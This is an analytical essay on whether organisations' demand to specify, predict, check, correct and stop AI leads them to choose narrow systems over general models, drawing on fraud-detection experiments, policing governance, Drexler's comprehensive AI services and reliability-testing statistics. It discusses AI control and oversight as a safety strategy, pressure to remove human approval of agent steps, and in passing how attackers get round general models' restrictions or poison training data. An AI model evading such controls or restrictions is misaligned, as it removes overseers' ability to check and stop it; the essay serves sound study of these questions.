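# Does demand for controllability push actors toward narrow rather than general AI?

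## What the question means and what would count as evidence

Organisations that adopt artificial intelligence can build or buy a system for a single task, or they can use a general-purpose model for that task. Some people argue that the organisations with the greatest need to predict, check and stop their AI will favour single-task systems. If they do, and continue to, market demand will support safety strategies that rely on narrow AI. Otherwise, those strategies will have to overcome market demand for general-purpose systems.

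A bank has only a moment to decide whether a card payment should go through. It usually uses a fraud classifier, a model trained on past payments with known outcomes to assign each new payment to one of a fixed set of categories, here fraudulent or legitimate. According to *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026), classifiers that combine many small decision trees are common in the industry because they are fast and accurate at high volume. The bank could instead describe each payment in words to a large language model and ask how risky it looks. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) presents this as attractive because language models can use the meaning of text in a payment record, which ordinary classifiers miss.

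*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared a classifier with three commercial language models on 16,140 payments from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange whose fraud problem is much like a bank's. The classifier returned a score in under a tenth of a second. The language models, shown only the current payment, took about 0.8 to 1.4 seconds on average and scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower on F1, a measure that combines the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent with the share of fraud that was blocked. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), by the same three researchers, had already found a language model that did no better than guessing on one of the datasets.

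Two of the three models closed most of the gap once they were also given the customer's recent payments. With added rules learned from past mistakes, the best language-model system caught far more of a sudden burst of fraud than the classifier did. But over the whole nine weeks, it had no statistically significant advantage over a classifier that the team retrained every month, when both systems blocked the same number of payments. In the design the researchers describe, the classifier screens every payment and the language model reviews the doubtful ones.

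### Narrow, general and in between

A narrow AI system, such as the fraud classifier, is built and tested for one defined task. General-purpose models, mainly large language models such as Claude and GPT, learn from broad data and can attempt many tasks on instruction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction, but allows a narrow system to perform a few very similar tasks.

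Generality comes in degrees, so the line between narrow and general AI is sometimes unclear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to related tasks like finding where a small molecule will bind. One could as easily call it narrow, since it is no use outside molecular biology. A good deal of the disagreement about whether some organisation "uses narrow AI" is probably disagreement about how general a system can be and still count as narrow.

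A restricted general model is a general-purpose model limited through its training data, filters, permissions or a fixed task setting. One example is the language model in the Coinbase system, which receives a set list of payment details and must answer with a single line giving a risk level from 1 to 5. If it produces anything else, the payment goes through by default. Other customers use the same commercial model to write code.

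An AI agent uses a model to take a series of actions toward a goal. A bank's agent might look up the customer's history, freeze the card and send the customer a message, with no employee approving each step. (Tan and colleagues call their language model a "decision agent", but it scores one payment in one pass, so it is not an agent in this sense.)

### Generality, capability and autonomy

Generality is the range of tasks a system can attempt, capability is how well it does them, and autonomy is how far it may act without a person approving each step. This distinction comes from *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023). In existing systems the three don't always rise together, though people often talk as if they did.

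A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy but not much generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score several systems from 0 to 5 on each property and give a Waymo car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality because it can discuss nearly anything but cannot act in the world without a person. AlphaFold 3 is extremely capable at predicting molecular structures but has almost no autonomy, since a biologist decides what to do with each prediction.

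Published scales don't always separate autonomy from generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, notes that autonomy rises with generality in one well-known set of levels, by Morris and colleagues. Even Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale partly measures breadth, because a system moves from level 1 to level 2 partly by automating a range of tasks instead of one. A firm that reports on a questionnaire that it avoids "highly autonomous AI" may therefore reveal very little about whether it prefers narrow systems.

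This matters because an organisation can often change autonomy by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it can operate a browser and other software, the same generality score as ChatGPT-3.5 but a higher autonomy score. The comparison isn't clean because the models differ, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argue that a single model's profile can vary hugely with the tools people attach to it. A bank worried about control could remove the tools and keep the general model. Anyone who thinks that demand for control leads to narrow AI has to explain why organisations wouldn't just do that.

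### The parts of controllability

The ISO/IEC specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, who may be an authorised person or another outside agent, intervene in how an AI system functions. The controller must be able to observe the system's state, and the system must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The specification calls the condition of a system that can no longer receive or execute instructions an "out of control state".

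That covers checking, correcting and stopping. An organisation choosing between systems also cares whether it can specify and predict what they do. The same specification uses a definition of control from engineering, which is comparing actual output with expected output and acting on the difference, and this requires having an expectation first. So controllability here means the degree to which the responsible people can specify, predict, check, correct and stop what a system does.

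Specifying means stating in advance what the system should and should not do. The Coinbase classifier gives every payment a continuous score, so an operator can rank the payments and block exactly 5% of them. The language model gives one of five grades, so the operator has to choose a cutoff grade and accept whatever share of payments falls above it. Predicting means knowing before the payments arrive how the system will treat them. Tan and colleagues failed at this when they let the language models keep free-text notes on their past errors. The share of payments blocked rose from between 5% and 9% to between 15% and 41%, depending on the model.

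Fraud decisions are hard to check whichever system the bank picks. The bank mostly confirms fraud when customers dispute a charge weeks later, and it never learns whether a payment it blocked was legitimate.

The classifier may be the weaker option for correcting errors. The team retrained it monthly, while the language-model system could take on new rules every week. A separate program tested each rule against confirmed outcomes before admitting it, people could read the rules, and the rules could change only borderline decisions. Stopping means overriding the system or switching it off, which requires a fallback. Because the classifier already screened every payment, an operator could turn off the language model and keep screening payments.

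Reliability, unlike controllability, is how consistently a system gives acceptable results under the conditions in which people use it. A vendor's sealed fraud score might be right nearly all the time even though the bank cannot adjust it. A list of handwritten rules is easy to read, change and switch off, but it may miss most of the fraud. ISO/IEC treat controllability as something that can improve reliability, which only makes sense if the two are distinct. They are connected through assurance, which is evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system's errors stay within a stated limit. Assurance helps people predict a system by measuring how reliable it has been. But a test showing that one system makes fewer mistakes than another does not by itself show that it is easier to control.

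Control over a supplier is a separate kind of control, and wanting it is poor evidence of a preference for narrow AI. A bank that rents a language model depends on a company that can change or withdraw it, and Tan and colleagues name limited control over model upgrades as a drawback of commercial models. To avoid this, they took Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller language model, trained it further on fraud outcomes and ran it on hardware they controlled, where it detected fraud about as well as the commercial version. This solved the supplier problem, but they were still using a restricted general model. A bank can also buy a narrow classifier from a vendor and have no say over it.

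### Three predictions

The claim that demand for controllability pushes organisations toward narrow AI makes three predictions:

1. Actors who prize control choose narrow systems.
2. They do so because of control, and not because of cost, speed or habit.
3. The preference lasts as general models improve.

Banks' use of fraud classifiers is weak evidence for prediction 1, because a company indifferent to control might use them too. Stronger evidence would be that organisations under strict control requirements choose narrow systems more often than others doing the same work, or that a single organisation keeps narrow systems for its most dangerous decisions and uses general models elsewhere. The prediction fails if organisations with such requirements use general models for high-stakes tasks about as readily as everyone else.

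An organisation that restricts a general model to one task shows a preference for narrow *use*. But it still pays the developers of general models, and the model's wider abilities are still there if someone loosens the restrictions. Such a choice therefore counts against the claim that demand for controllability pushes actors toward narrow rather than general AI. It would support the weaker claim that demand for control shapes how organisations deploy general models.

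Prediction 2 is harder to test because narrow systems tend to be cheap, fast and already installed, and are often better at the job. The Coinbase case is evidence against it. Tan and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity and not for the company, cite latency and cost as the reasons not to replace the classifier altogether. At 1.82 cents a call for one of the models, a million payments a day would cost about $18,000. The best supporting evidence would be an organisation that turned down a general model equal to its narrow system in accuracy, price and speed, and gave control as the reason. If many organisations switched to general models as soon as prices fell, that would be evidence against the prediction. Habit can be tested separately by comparing old firms with new ones that have nothing installed. If habit isn't the cause, both should choose narrow systems about equally often.

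A bank that cites cost when it rejects a general model may mean that each call is expensive, or that testing the model well enough to satisfy an auditor is expensive. The testing expense reflects a demand for controllability, but a questionnaire with a single "cost" box won't distinguish it from the expense of calls.

Testing Prediction 3 requires records over time. It is supported if organisations keep their narrow systems after general models have caught up on accuracy, price and speed. Evidence against it would be control-minded organisations using narrow systems less as general models get better at the same tasks. General models have to be compared on the task itself, because a newer model may not be better at it. On the Coinbase payments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to customer history scored 1.8 points above the original classifier on F1, but its successor, Sonnet 5, scored 15 points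 below the classifier. The newer Opus and GPT models also did worse than their predecessors. This is only one dataset, and the scoring allowed no extended reasoning. Extended reasoning might have helped the newer models, but it would have been far too slow, since a typical payment took 47 seconds when the team tried it with Sonnet 4.6.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a need for control might favour narrow systems and when that reasoning fails, but it can't show whether the reasoning affects what actors do, or by how much.

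Experiments are the best source on whether narrow systems are more accurate or more predictable, because they put narrow and general systems on the same task and the same data. They don't directly measure what organisations choose, and their results may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release fail to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The Coinbase test has a version of this problem. Its precision figures don't describe the live system, because the researchers kept all the confirmed fraud but only a sample of the honest payments.

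Surveys, such as those of banks, cover many organisations at once and can be used to collect their reasons for choosing a system. But respondents give only the reasons they are willing to state, and the answer categories often don't separate how general a system is from how autonomous it is.

Case records such as contracts, audits and accounts of deployment are the strongest evidence on choice because they show what an organisation bought, what it allowed the system to do, and when it changed its decision. But organisations publish what suits them and often leave out the reasons for their decisions, so the records are incomplete. For example, Coinbase's policy bars the researchers from disclosing what share of payments the test data represent or how the company routes payments between systems, so an outsider can't tell how much of the work the language model would do.

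## Theory: why control might favour narrow systems, and why it might not

To train a classifier, developers have to define the task exactly, collect examples labelled with the right answers, and measure how often the model gets them wrong. Someone who gives the same job to a large language model can skip these steps and write a prompt. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that these steps provided most of the assurance. If they are right, an organisation that needs to predict and check what its AI does has a reason to choose a narrow system even when a general model does the job about as well.

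### What a fixed task makes measurable

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, start from four things usually required of public-sector AI: accuracy, lack of bias, explanation and accountability. A narrow tool that compares two photographs of faces returns a match score. Each pair of photographs either shows the same person or doesn't, so developers can count the tool's errors. They can also count the errors for each ethnic group and, if the tool does worse on one, change the training data. To learn what drives a score, they can alter the inputs gradually and see how it changes. The tool contributes only the score, so everyone knows where the officer's own judgement and responsibility begin.

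The same police force might ask a language model to summarise witness statements. Many different summaries would be acceptable, and a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true, so nobody can say what the error rate is. The model's choice of words may also be biased, for example if it tends to call people from one ethnic group "aggressive" and people from another "distressed" for the same behaviour. Finding such bias requires reading many summaries closely. The model will give reasons for what it wrote, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which such reasons left out the factors that had determined the output. They also cite a study with nearly 77,000 participants in which the changes that made language models more persuasive made them less accurate.

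The usual safeguard is to have a person review the output. This works for a match score because the officer has information about the case that the tool lacks. But to check a summary, the officer has to read the original statement, which is the work the force wanted to avoid. Relins and Birks conclude that a force can't have both the full time savings and meaningful review. That goes a little too far, since checking a summary often takes less time than writing one, and a supervisor could check a random sample thoroughly. But omissions, which may be the errors that matter most, are hard to catch without reading the original.

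Relins and Birks also do not think that a police force can solve the problem by reserving general models for low-stakes work, because a supervisor may use a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger. They recommend that public bodies choose a narrow tool wherever they have the data and expertise to build one, and that police forces pause operational use of general models until researchers have the methods and findings needed to describe how the models behave in particular policing tasks. They accept that a narrow tool will often not be viable and that narrow tools have a bad record in criminal justice, but they argue that people can find out how bad a narrow tool is.

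Most of this argument is about open-ended output, which a general model doesn't have to produce. Suppose the force restricts a language model to sorting incident reports into ten categories. Then there are right answers, or at least answers that experienced officers mostly agree on, so the force can count errors, compare them across groups, and vary the wording of a report to see when the category changes. It can do all this without access to the model's internals.

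Relins and Birks reject this solution. They write that "the distinction must follow the model, not the wrapper," because a general model's biases and other dispositions carry over into every tool built on it. The biases do carry over, but when a tool only sorts items into ten categories, they affect the force mainly by producing wrong categories, which the force can count just as it would for a narrow tool. So most of the control over accuracy and bias seems to come from fixing the task rather than from using a narrow model. A narrow model still has some advantages, such as training data that people can inspect and no wider abilities for anyone to unlock, but these matter less than whether the tool produces a match score or a page of prose.

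Relins and Birks also value narrow AI for being hard to build. Because it requires labelled data and specialists, there are few enough systems for regulators and auditors to keep up with. This is a good reason for a regulator to worry about general models, but it doesn't give an individual police force a reason to choose narrow AI, the slower and more expensive option.

### Specification and bounded services

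For Relins and Birks, a fixed task makes measurement possible. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) put more weight on specification itself. Software engineers divide a large system into modules, specify each one, and test it separately or even prove it correct. Because SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, does one thing, researchers have been able to study it for decades, and a huge amount of other software now relies on it.

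Engineers can also use a specification to determine which permissions a module needs. A model that only labels text doesn't need the internet, the file system or the webcam, so if someone hacks it, the damage is limited to what it can access. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that large general models are easier to attack. Their developers train them on huge, mixed web datasets in which malicious examples are hard to spot, and a long input gives an attacker more room to get around the model's restrictions.

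They count a system as specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few well-specified things, however complex it is inside. A language model that users can access only through a single function would qualify. The permissions argument therefore supports restricting a general model as much as it supports building a narrow one, and only the point about attacks is an argument against the general model itself.

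Their other difficulty is that many useful tasks are hard to specify. Some are too complicated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suspect that a complete formal description of many tasks would take more than a million lines of code. For others, such as content moderation, people disagree about what the right answer is. Their proposed solution is to specify who decides and how, much as constitutions specify how to make laws without listing them all. This is sensible, but it applies equally to narrow and general systems. If nobody can say what counts as hate speech, training a classifier on the question just builds in the opinions of whoever labelled the training data.

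Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made a related argument about far more powerful systems. People want AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. Developers can therefore provide each service with a system built for a bounded task, and can increasingly automate the development of new systems. Once they can do this, Drexler argues, there is little practical reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one self-improving agent with open-ended goals. He calls the alternative comprehensive AI services, and later writers have treated it as a safety plan as well as a forecast.

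Drexler also thinks services would be easier to control. Engineers can test a vision component by itself and reuse it once it proves stable, limit the information each component receives, and have independently built systems check one another. These measures would reduce performance only slightly, because the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less capacity it has left for anything else.

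But Drexler is arguing against open-ended agents, so his argument bears more on autonomy and goals than on generality. He describes the systems he has in mind as "differentiated (but not necessarily narrow)" and expects a translation service to benefit from extensive knowledge of the world. A language model restricted to translating contracts would count as a service in his sense. He also says that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. If so, removing the practical motive for building AGI won't be enough to prevent it.

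### How many tests a warrant takes

The lower the error rate an organisation wants to warrant, meaning to state as a limit and back with evidence, the more tests it needs. If a system fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* tests with no failures, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To warrant a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests with no failures.

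In practice it will often need more, because a single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 tests, and two raise it to about 63,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI controllers, notes that the number climbs rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. A system therefore has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure.

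The tests also have to resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists this as a separate condition from having enough tests, and adds a third condition, that good results must not depend on the particular examples chosen. The third condition is a serious problem for language models. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that small changes in the form of a harmful request, without changing its meaning, switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Thirty thousand tests in one format may therefore provide little evidence of how a model will behave in another.

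Each kind of use needs its own tests, too. Drug regulators use the same 3/*n* rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups such as age bands. If 3,000 people take a drug with no cases of liver failure, the upper limit on the rate for the whole group is about 1 in 1,000. If only 300 of them were over 75, the limit for that age group is about 1 in 100. A bank that uses one language model for twenty different jobs, and wants to warrant a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 for each, needs about 30,000 tests per job, or 600,000 in total.

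Twenty narrow tools would also need 600,000 tests, because the number of tests depends on the number of uses, not the number of models. This argument for narrow systems is therefore weaker than it looks. But the developer of a narrow tool already has data to test it with. Training a fraud classifier requires payments whose outcomes are known, and the developer can set some of them aside for testing. A manager who writes a prompt for a general model has no such collection. So the general model isn't harder to test on a fixed task, but it is much easier to deploy without testing.

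Specification can reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that must fail no more than once in a billion runs. Showing this by sampling would take about three billion runs without a failure. If engineers can prove the program correct on some of its inputs, they only need to sample the rest. If the proofs covered 99% of the cases that arise in use, about 30 million runs would be enough.

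Researchers can prove safety properties of some very small narrow systems, an advantage that restricting a general model can't provide. Levy and Perl describe how researchers did this for an experimental neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but that network has about 300 neurons, and the methods become impractical beyond a few thousand. Most commercial image and text classifiers are also far too large. For these, Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a defined range of inputs, and that testers then estimate the failure rate by sampling. Because this method treats the model as a black box, it requires a well-defined task but not a narrow model.

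Testers may also be able to choose their samples better. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that language models' failures cluster in particular kinds of input, so testers who concentrate on those need many fewer samples to estimate a rare failure rate. They have to find the clusters first, which is presumably easier for arithmetic problems than for witness statements.

Even for a narrow system, a warrant can require an impractical amount of testing. A self-driving car has one task, but *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation RAND, calculates that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. With the fleets of the time, that would have taken decades or centuries. Kaur shows that tests of ordinary size are quite informative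 about common failures: 299 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The statistics matter most for an organisation whose tolerable error rate lies somewhere in between, where a warrant is possible but requires a lot of testing.

### A worked example

These invented figures illustrate how accuracy, price and assurance trade off. An organisation makes one million decisions a year. A narrow tool costs 1,000,000 to build, including its labelled data, and gets 0.5% of decisions wrong. A general model costs 100,000 to set up and gets 1% wrong. Running costs are the same.

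The narrow tool costs 900,000 more and prevents 5,000 errors in the first year, so it pays for itself that year if each error costs more than 180. The break-even cost per error rises steeply as the general model improves.

| General model's error rate | Extra errors a year, compared with the narrow tool | Cost per error above which the narrow tool pays in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 5,000 | 180 |
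| 0.8% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.6% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.5% or lower | None | No such cost |

If the general model's error rate is 0.6%, the narrow tool makes sense only if an error costs more than 900. Once the general model reaches 0.5%, no cost of error justifies the narrow tool. A longer horizon helps the narrow tool only while it is more accurate. Over five years, for example, the earlier threshold of 180 falls to 36.

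So far the organisation cares about errors and money, not control as such. Control matters if the organisation has to plan for the highest error rate its tests leave plausible rather than the rate it measured. Suppose the general model made 5 errors in 1,000 tests. The measured rate is 0.5%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1.05%. The narrow tool made 500 errors in 100,000 tests, which is also 0.5%, but its upper limit is only about 0.54%. If a regulator requires the organisation to plan for the upper limits, the narrow tool counts as preventing about 5,100 errors a year, and the threshold returns to about 176.

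This is the clearest theoretical case of a demand for control leading to a preference for narrow AI, because the two systems are equally accurate and only the evidence differs. But the preference could disappear if the organisation ran the same 100,000 test cases on the general model. That would cost $1,820 at 1.82 cents a call, the price of one of the models in the Coinbase comparison.

The labelled cases may cost more. If the organisation has to pay 5 for each of 100,000 labels, setting up the general model costs 600,000 instead of 100,000. The threshold at an error rate of 0.6% then drops from 900 to 400, which helps the narrow tool. But with equal error rates and equal evidence, the general model is still 400,000 cheaper, so the demand for assurance reduces its price advantage without reversing it.

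The preference will last only if the warranted rates still differ after the organisation has paid for testing. The most plausible reason they would is that models change. Relins and Birks point out that approval of one version of a model is no assurance about its successors, and a supplier may replace a version on its own schedule. An organisation can reduce this problem by running a fixed copy of a general model itself, as Tan and colleagues did in their fraud tests. Another possible reason is that some tasks have open-ended output, for which nobody can write down the right answers however much the organisation spends. But a narrow classifier can't produce open-ended output such as a summary, so for those tasks the choice is between a general model and a person.

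### The counter-case

Drexler's report appeared in early 2019, shortly before developers turned to foundation models, general-purpose models that others can cheaply adapt to particular tasks. It hardly discusses them. If every service needed a model trained from scratch, developers would naturally build specialised systems. But training a new model for each task makes little sense when thousands of users can share the cost of one.

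The effect is greatest for tasks with few decisions. With 10,000 decisions a year instead of a million, the narrow tool in the worked example prevents only 50 errors, and each error has to cost more than 18,000 for the tool to pay for itself in its first year. Most organisations have a few tasks with millions of decisions and a very large number with a few thousand. Building a narrow tool also takes labour. In the independently published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty design choices, from the type of model to the rule for ending training.

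The best reply is that large models cost more to run than small ones. An organisation that makes millions of decisions a year therefore has reason to take a general model, adapt it to the task and compress it as far as the task allows. The result may be about as specialised as anything Drexler imagined. But the reason for choosing a narrow system here is cost, so this does not support the claim that demand for control favours narrow systems.

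A better reply about control is that tools adapted from the same foundation model may share its faults. If a bank uses one such tool to check another, both could miss the same fraud. Drexler's scheme, in which systems check one another, requires them to be independent, and a separately trained narrow model is more independent than another tool adapted from the same model. But an organisation needs only one such model for an independent check, and can use general models for everything else.

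Another objection is that general agents have value that a set of services can't match. The economist Robin Hanson collected several versions of it in a blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected services to come first, but thought that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He pointed to deep learning, where systems trained as a whole, from raw input to final output, had repeatedly beaten those that engineers divided into stages. Another researcher, Richard Ngo, argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to put those abilities in one system. He also argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something competitive.

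Drexler's approach would also be slower, because people would break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower tasks and check them along the way. Peter McCluskey, a third critic, guessed that this might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with an agent that handled the whole problem. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay alone would be a strong reason to use an agent, although he found the cancer example uncomfortably close to one.

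Hanson replies by drawing on the history of firms and software. Most scholars now reject the long-standing prediction that giant companies would absorb everything because doing more under one roof looks efficient. Firms tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract, and they buy the rest. Hanson adds that programmers have often underestimated how hard it is to build large systems without internal structure, and he expects broader AI systems to need more of that structure.

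Shah seems to have been closer to the truth about how developers build models. General-purpose language models learn many tasks through one training process, and they have replaced much of the earlier software built from separate language components. But Hanson's contract test is still useful for the organisations that deploy AI. A fraud score is easy to describe in a contract, and a bank can buy it from anyone or build it, but handling a customer's complaint from start to finish is harder to describe. Bounded systems will probably last in work that is easy to specify, and general agents will probably become more common in work that isn't, whatever the organisation's attitude to control.

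Since autonomy is separate from generality, an organisation can also have a general model draft a plan and let a person approve each step. The organisation will be under pressure to drop the approvals when they slow things down or when the person starts to add more mistakes than they catch. In chess, a human working with a program could beat the program alone for about a decade, until the human began to add more mistakes than they caught. This is a pressure toward autonomy, however, and an organisation using narrow systems could give in to it too.

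Dividing a system into narrow components may make it easier to understand, but demonstrating its reliability by testing each component separately can take far more tests. Suppose a process runs through ten components, any of which can spoil the result, and an organisation wants to show that the whole process fails no more than once in 10,000 runs. If it divides the allowed failure rate equally among the components, each can fail no more than once in 100,000 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes 300,000 tests without a failure for each component, or three million in all. Testing the process from end to end takes 30,000, a hundredth as many.

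One argument for modules is that engineers can reuse a component's tests in every system that contains it, while an end-to-end test covers one arrangement and has to be repeated when anything changes. A failed end-to-end test also doesn't show which part was at fault. Organisations that want to correct a system as well as predict its behaviour would probably want both kinds of test. One general component may be enough to lose the advantages of narrowness in a mixed process. Relins and Birks would treat a whole chain as general-purpose if a general model performs any step in it.

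The last objection is that narrow systems fail on unforeseen inputs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation but warn against taking it too far. They borrow the biological term hypertelia, for features that have grown so much they become a burden, such as a deer's overgrown antlers. A tool that fits one setting too closely may stop working when the setting changes. General models are trained on much more varied data, and at Coinbase the best language-model system's clear win over the classifier came during the sudden burst of fraud.

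El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise a related point from statistics, Stein's paradox. When someone has three or more separate quantities to estimate, a method that uses all the data together can always achieve a lower total expected error than estimating each from its own data. This suggests that learning many tasks together is better on average. But the guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of any one quantity can get worse, and an organisation that answers for a single task may not care that the average improved. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves object that the combined method may need far more computing power and that it lets anyone who plants bad data in one place affect everything else.

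The best way to deal with unforeseen inputs is to specify which inputs a narrow system may handle and pass everything else to a person or a more general system. A general model will usually give a fluent answer to a case it doesn't understand, which makes the failure harder to notice. A narrow tool that accepts only card payments in a set format rejects anything that doesn't fit. This works well when unfamiliar inputs look unfamiliar, but a new type of fraud arrives in the same format as any other payment, so the tool accepts it and gives it a low risk score. Tests run before the new fraud appeared can't show how well either system will handle it. An organisation worried about such cases has good reason to run a narrow and a general system side by side and look closely at the cases where they disagree.

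## Experiments: specialised and general models on the same tasks

A narrow system is an easy choice for an organisation that wants control if it is also more accurate, and in tests published up to November 2026 it often is. Models trained on many labelled examples of a task usually beat general models given only instructions. General models do better when labelled examples are scarce or when the cases have changed from those the narrow model was trained on. Some of the best scores come from general models trained further on the task, so the best model is often not strictly narrow.

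### Financial text

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a language model built by the financial data company Bloomberg, with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), Bloomberg's model far outscored three general models at judging the sentiment of financial text, including one 3.5 times its size. On general-purpose tests, it scored lower than that larger model and lower than PaLM, a model ten times its size.

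BloombergGPT is weak evidence about narrow AI because it was a general-purpose model trained on a lot of extra financial text. The models it outperformed were also those of its day. Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) still treated it as an open question how well the newest general models would handle financial text. General models now handle sentiment well. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 classified 93.6% of 2,264 sentences correctly, though all the human annotators had agreed on these sentences. Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model that a bank can run on its own computers, did about as well. For this task, then, a bank can keep a fixed copy of a general model without losing accuracy.

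General models did less well in the newest comparison. In *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, Liu, Huang and Yang (2026) compared two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with three versions of FinBERT. The decision models take a question in ordinary language and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They can attempt almost any classification on instruction, so they are general models restricted to one form of answer. FinBERT is a small language model trained on financial documents, and each version was then fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples of a single task. Each test had 1,000 items.

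| Task | FinBERT fine-tuned for the task | Jev | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in analysts' reports | 93% | 79% | 81% |
| Statements about the future in company filings | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| Environmental, social and governance topics | 99% | 94% | 94% |

The general models fell furthest behind on categories that are similar to each other. For example, FinBERT found 91% of the vague statements about the future, while Jev found 65% and GPT-6 Luna 53%. But on 12 of 13 tasks, one of the two decision models beat a simple classifier fitted to eight labelled examples per category. The exception was spotting fraud in company filings, where the test set had only 51 items. So FinBERT's advantage seems to come from the labelled examples it was trained on, and an organisation without such examples wouldn't have that advantage.

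Cost is becoming a weaker reason to train a text classifier. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that fine-tuned classifiers were roughly 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard sets of reviews, news and encyclopedia text. But at its price in the financial tests, GPT-6 Luna would cost only about $22 to $53 per million English sentences. That is a small expense for most organisations, and paying people to label a training set could easily cost more. GPT-6 Luna's delay of 0.6 to 0.7 seconds per request would still rule it out for some uses.

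### What labelled examples add

The pattern also holds well outside finance. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 published papers on language processing and replaced each paper's own model with Jev, giving it the paper's definitions but no examples. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets where they could score the replacement. It did so on all 8 test sets where the published method had not learned from the paper's labelled data, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and deliberately included hard cases, so the exact share means little, but the difference between the two groups is large.

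Šuppa and Kopčan's main explanation is that the labels depend on unwritten rules. In one set of hateful posts, the annotators used the category "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups, even when the posts didn't call for violence. Jev applied the category by its literal meaning and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators had assigned it to 150. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls to unwritten rules. These rules are probably only part of the explanation, because adding sentences that stated them raised scores by just 2.5 points on average, while a full search for better questions raised scores by 14.4.

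A classifier that has learned an unwritten rule scores higher, but the organisation using it may not know what the rule is. The general model literally applies a written definition that everyone can read. It may therefore be better on the "specify" part of controllability, even though it is less accurate.

Šuppa and Kopčan also gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus a further set for choosing between versions. They then measured how much of the gap between Jev and the published method each one closed. Small fine-tuned classifiers closed a median of 59%. Better-worded questions for Jev, with a simple statistical model fitted to its answers, closed 72%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight general model, closed 97% and took about an hour on one high-end chip. It significantly beat the small classifiers on 9 of the 13 tasks and lost to them on none. The gains came from the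 labels, and the general model made better use of them than the small classifiers did. An organisation that collects labels may therefore still end up with a restricted general model.

### Harmful content

Training on the task also usually helps with harmful content. Šuppa and Kopčan compared Jev with published methods on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories, giving rare and common ones equal weight. On a set of unsafe everyday advice, Jev scored 78.4 and the published method 96.5. On HateXplain, a set of hateful and offensive posts that they had to rebuild, Jev scored 55.6 and the published method 64.0. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) summarises a study in which language models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the rules of particular online communities, reached 72.5% to 77.9% accuracy and beat GPT-4o and two other larger models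 by an average of 11.5%.

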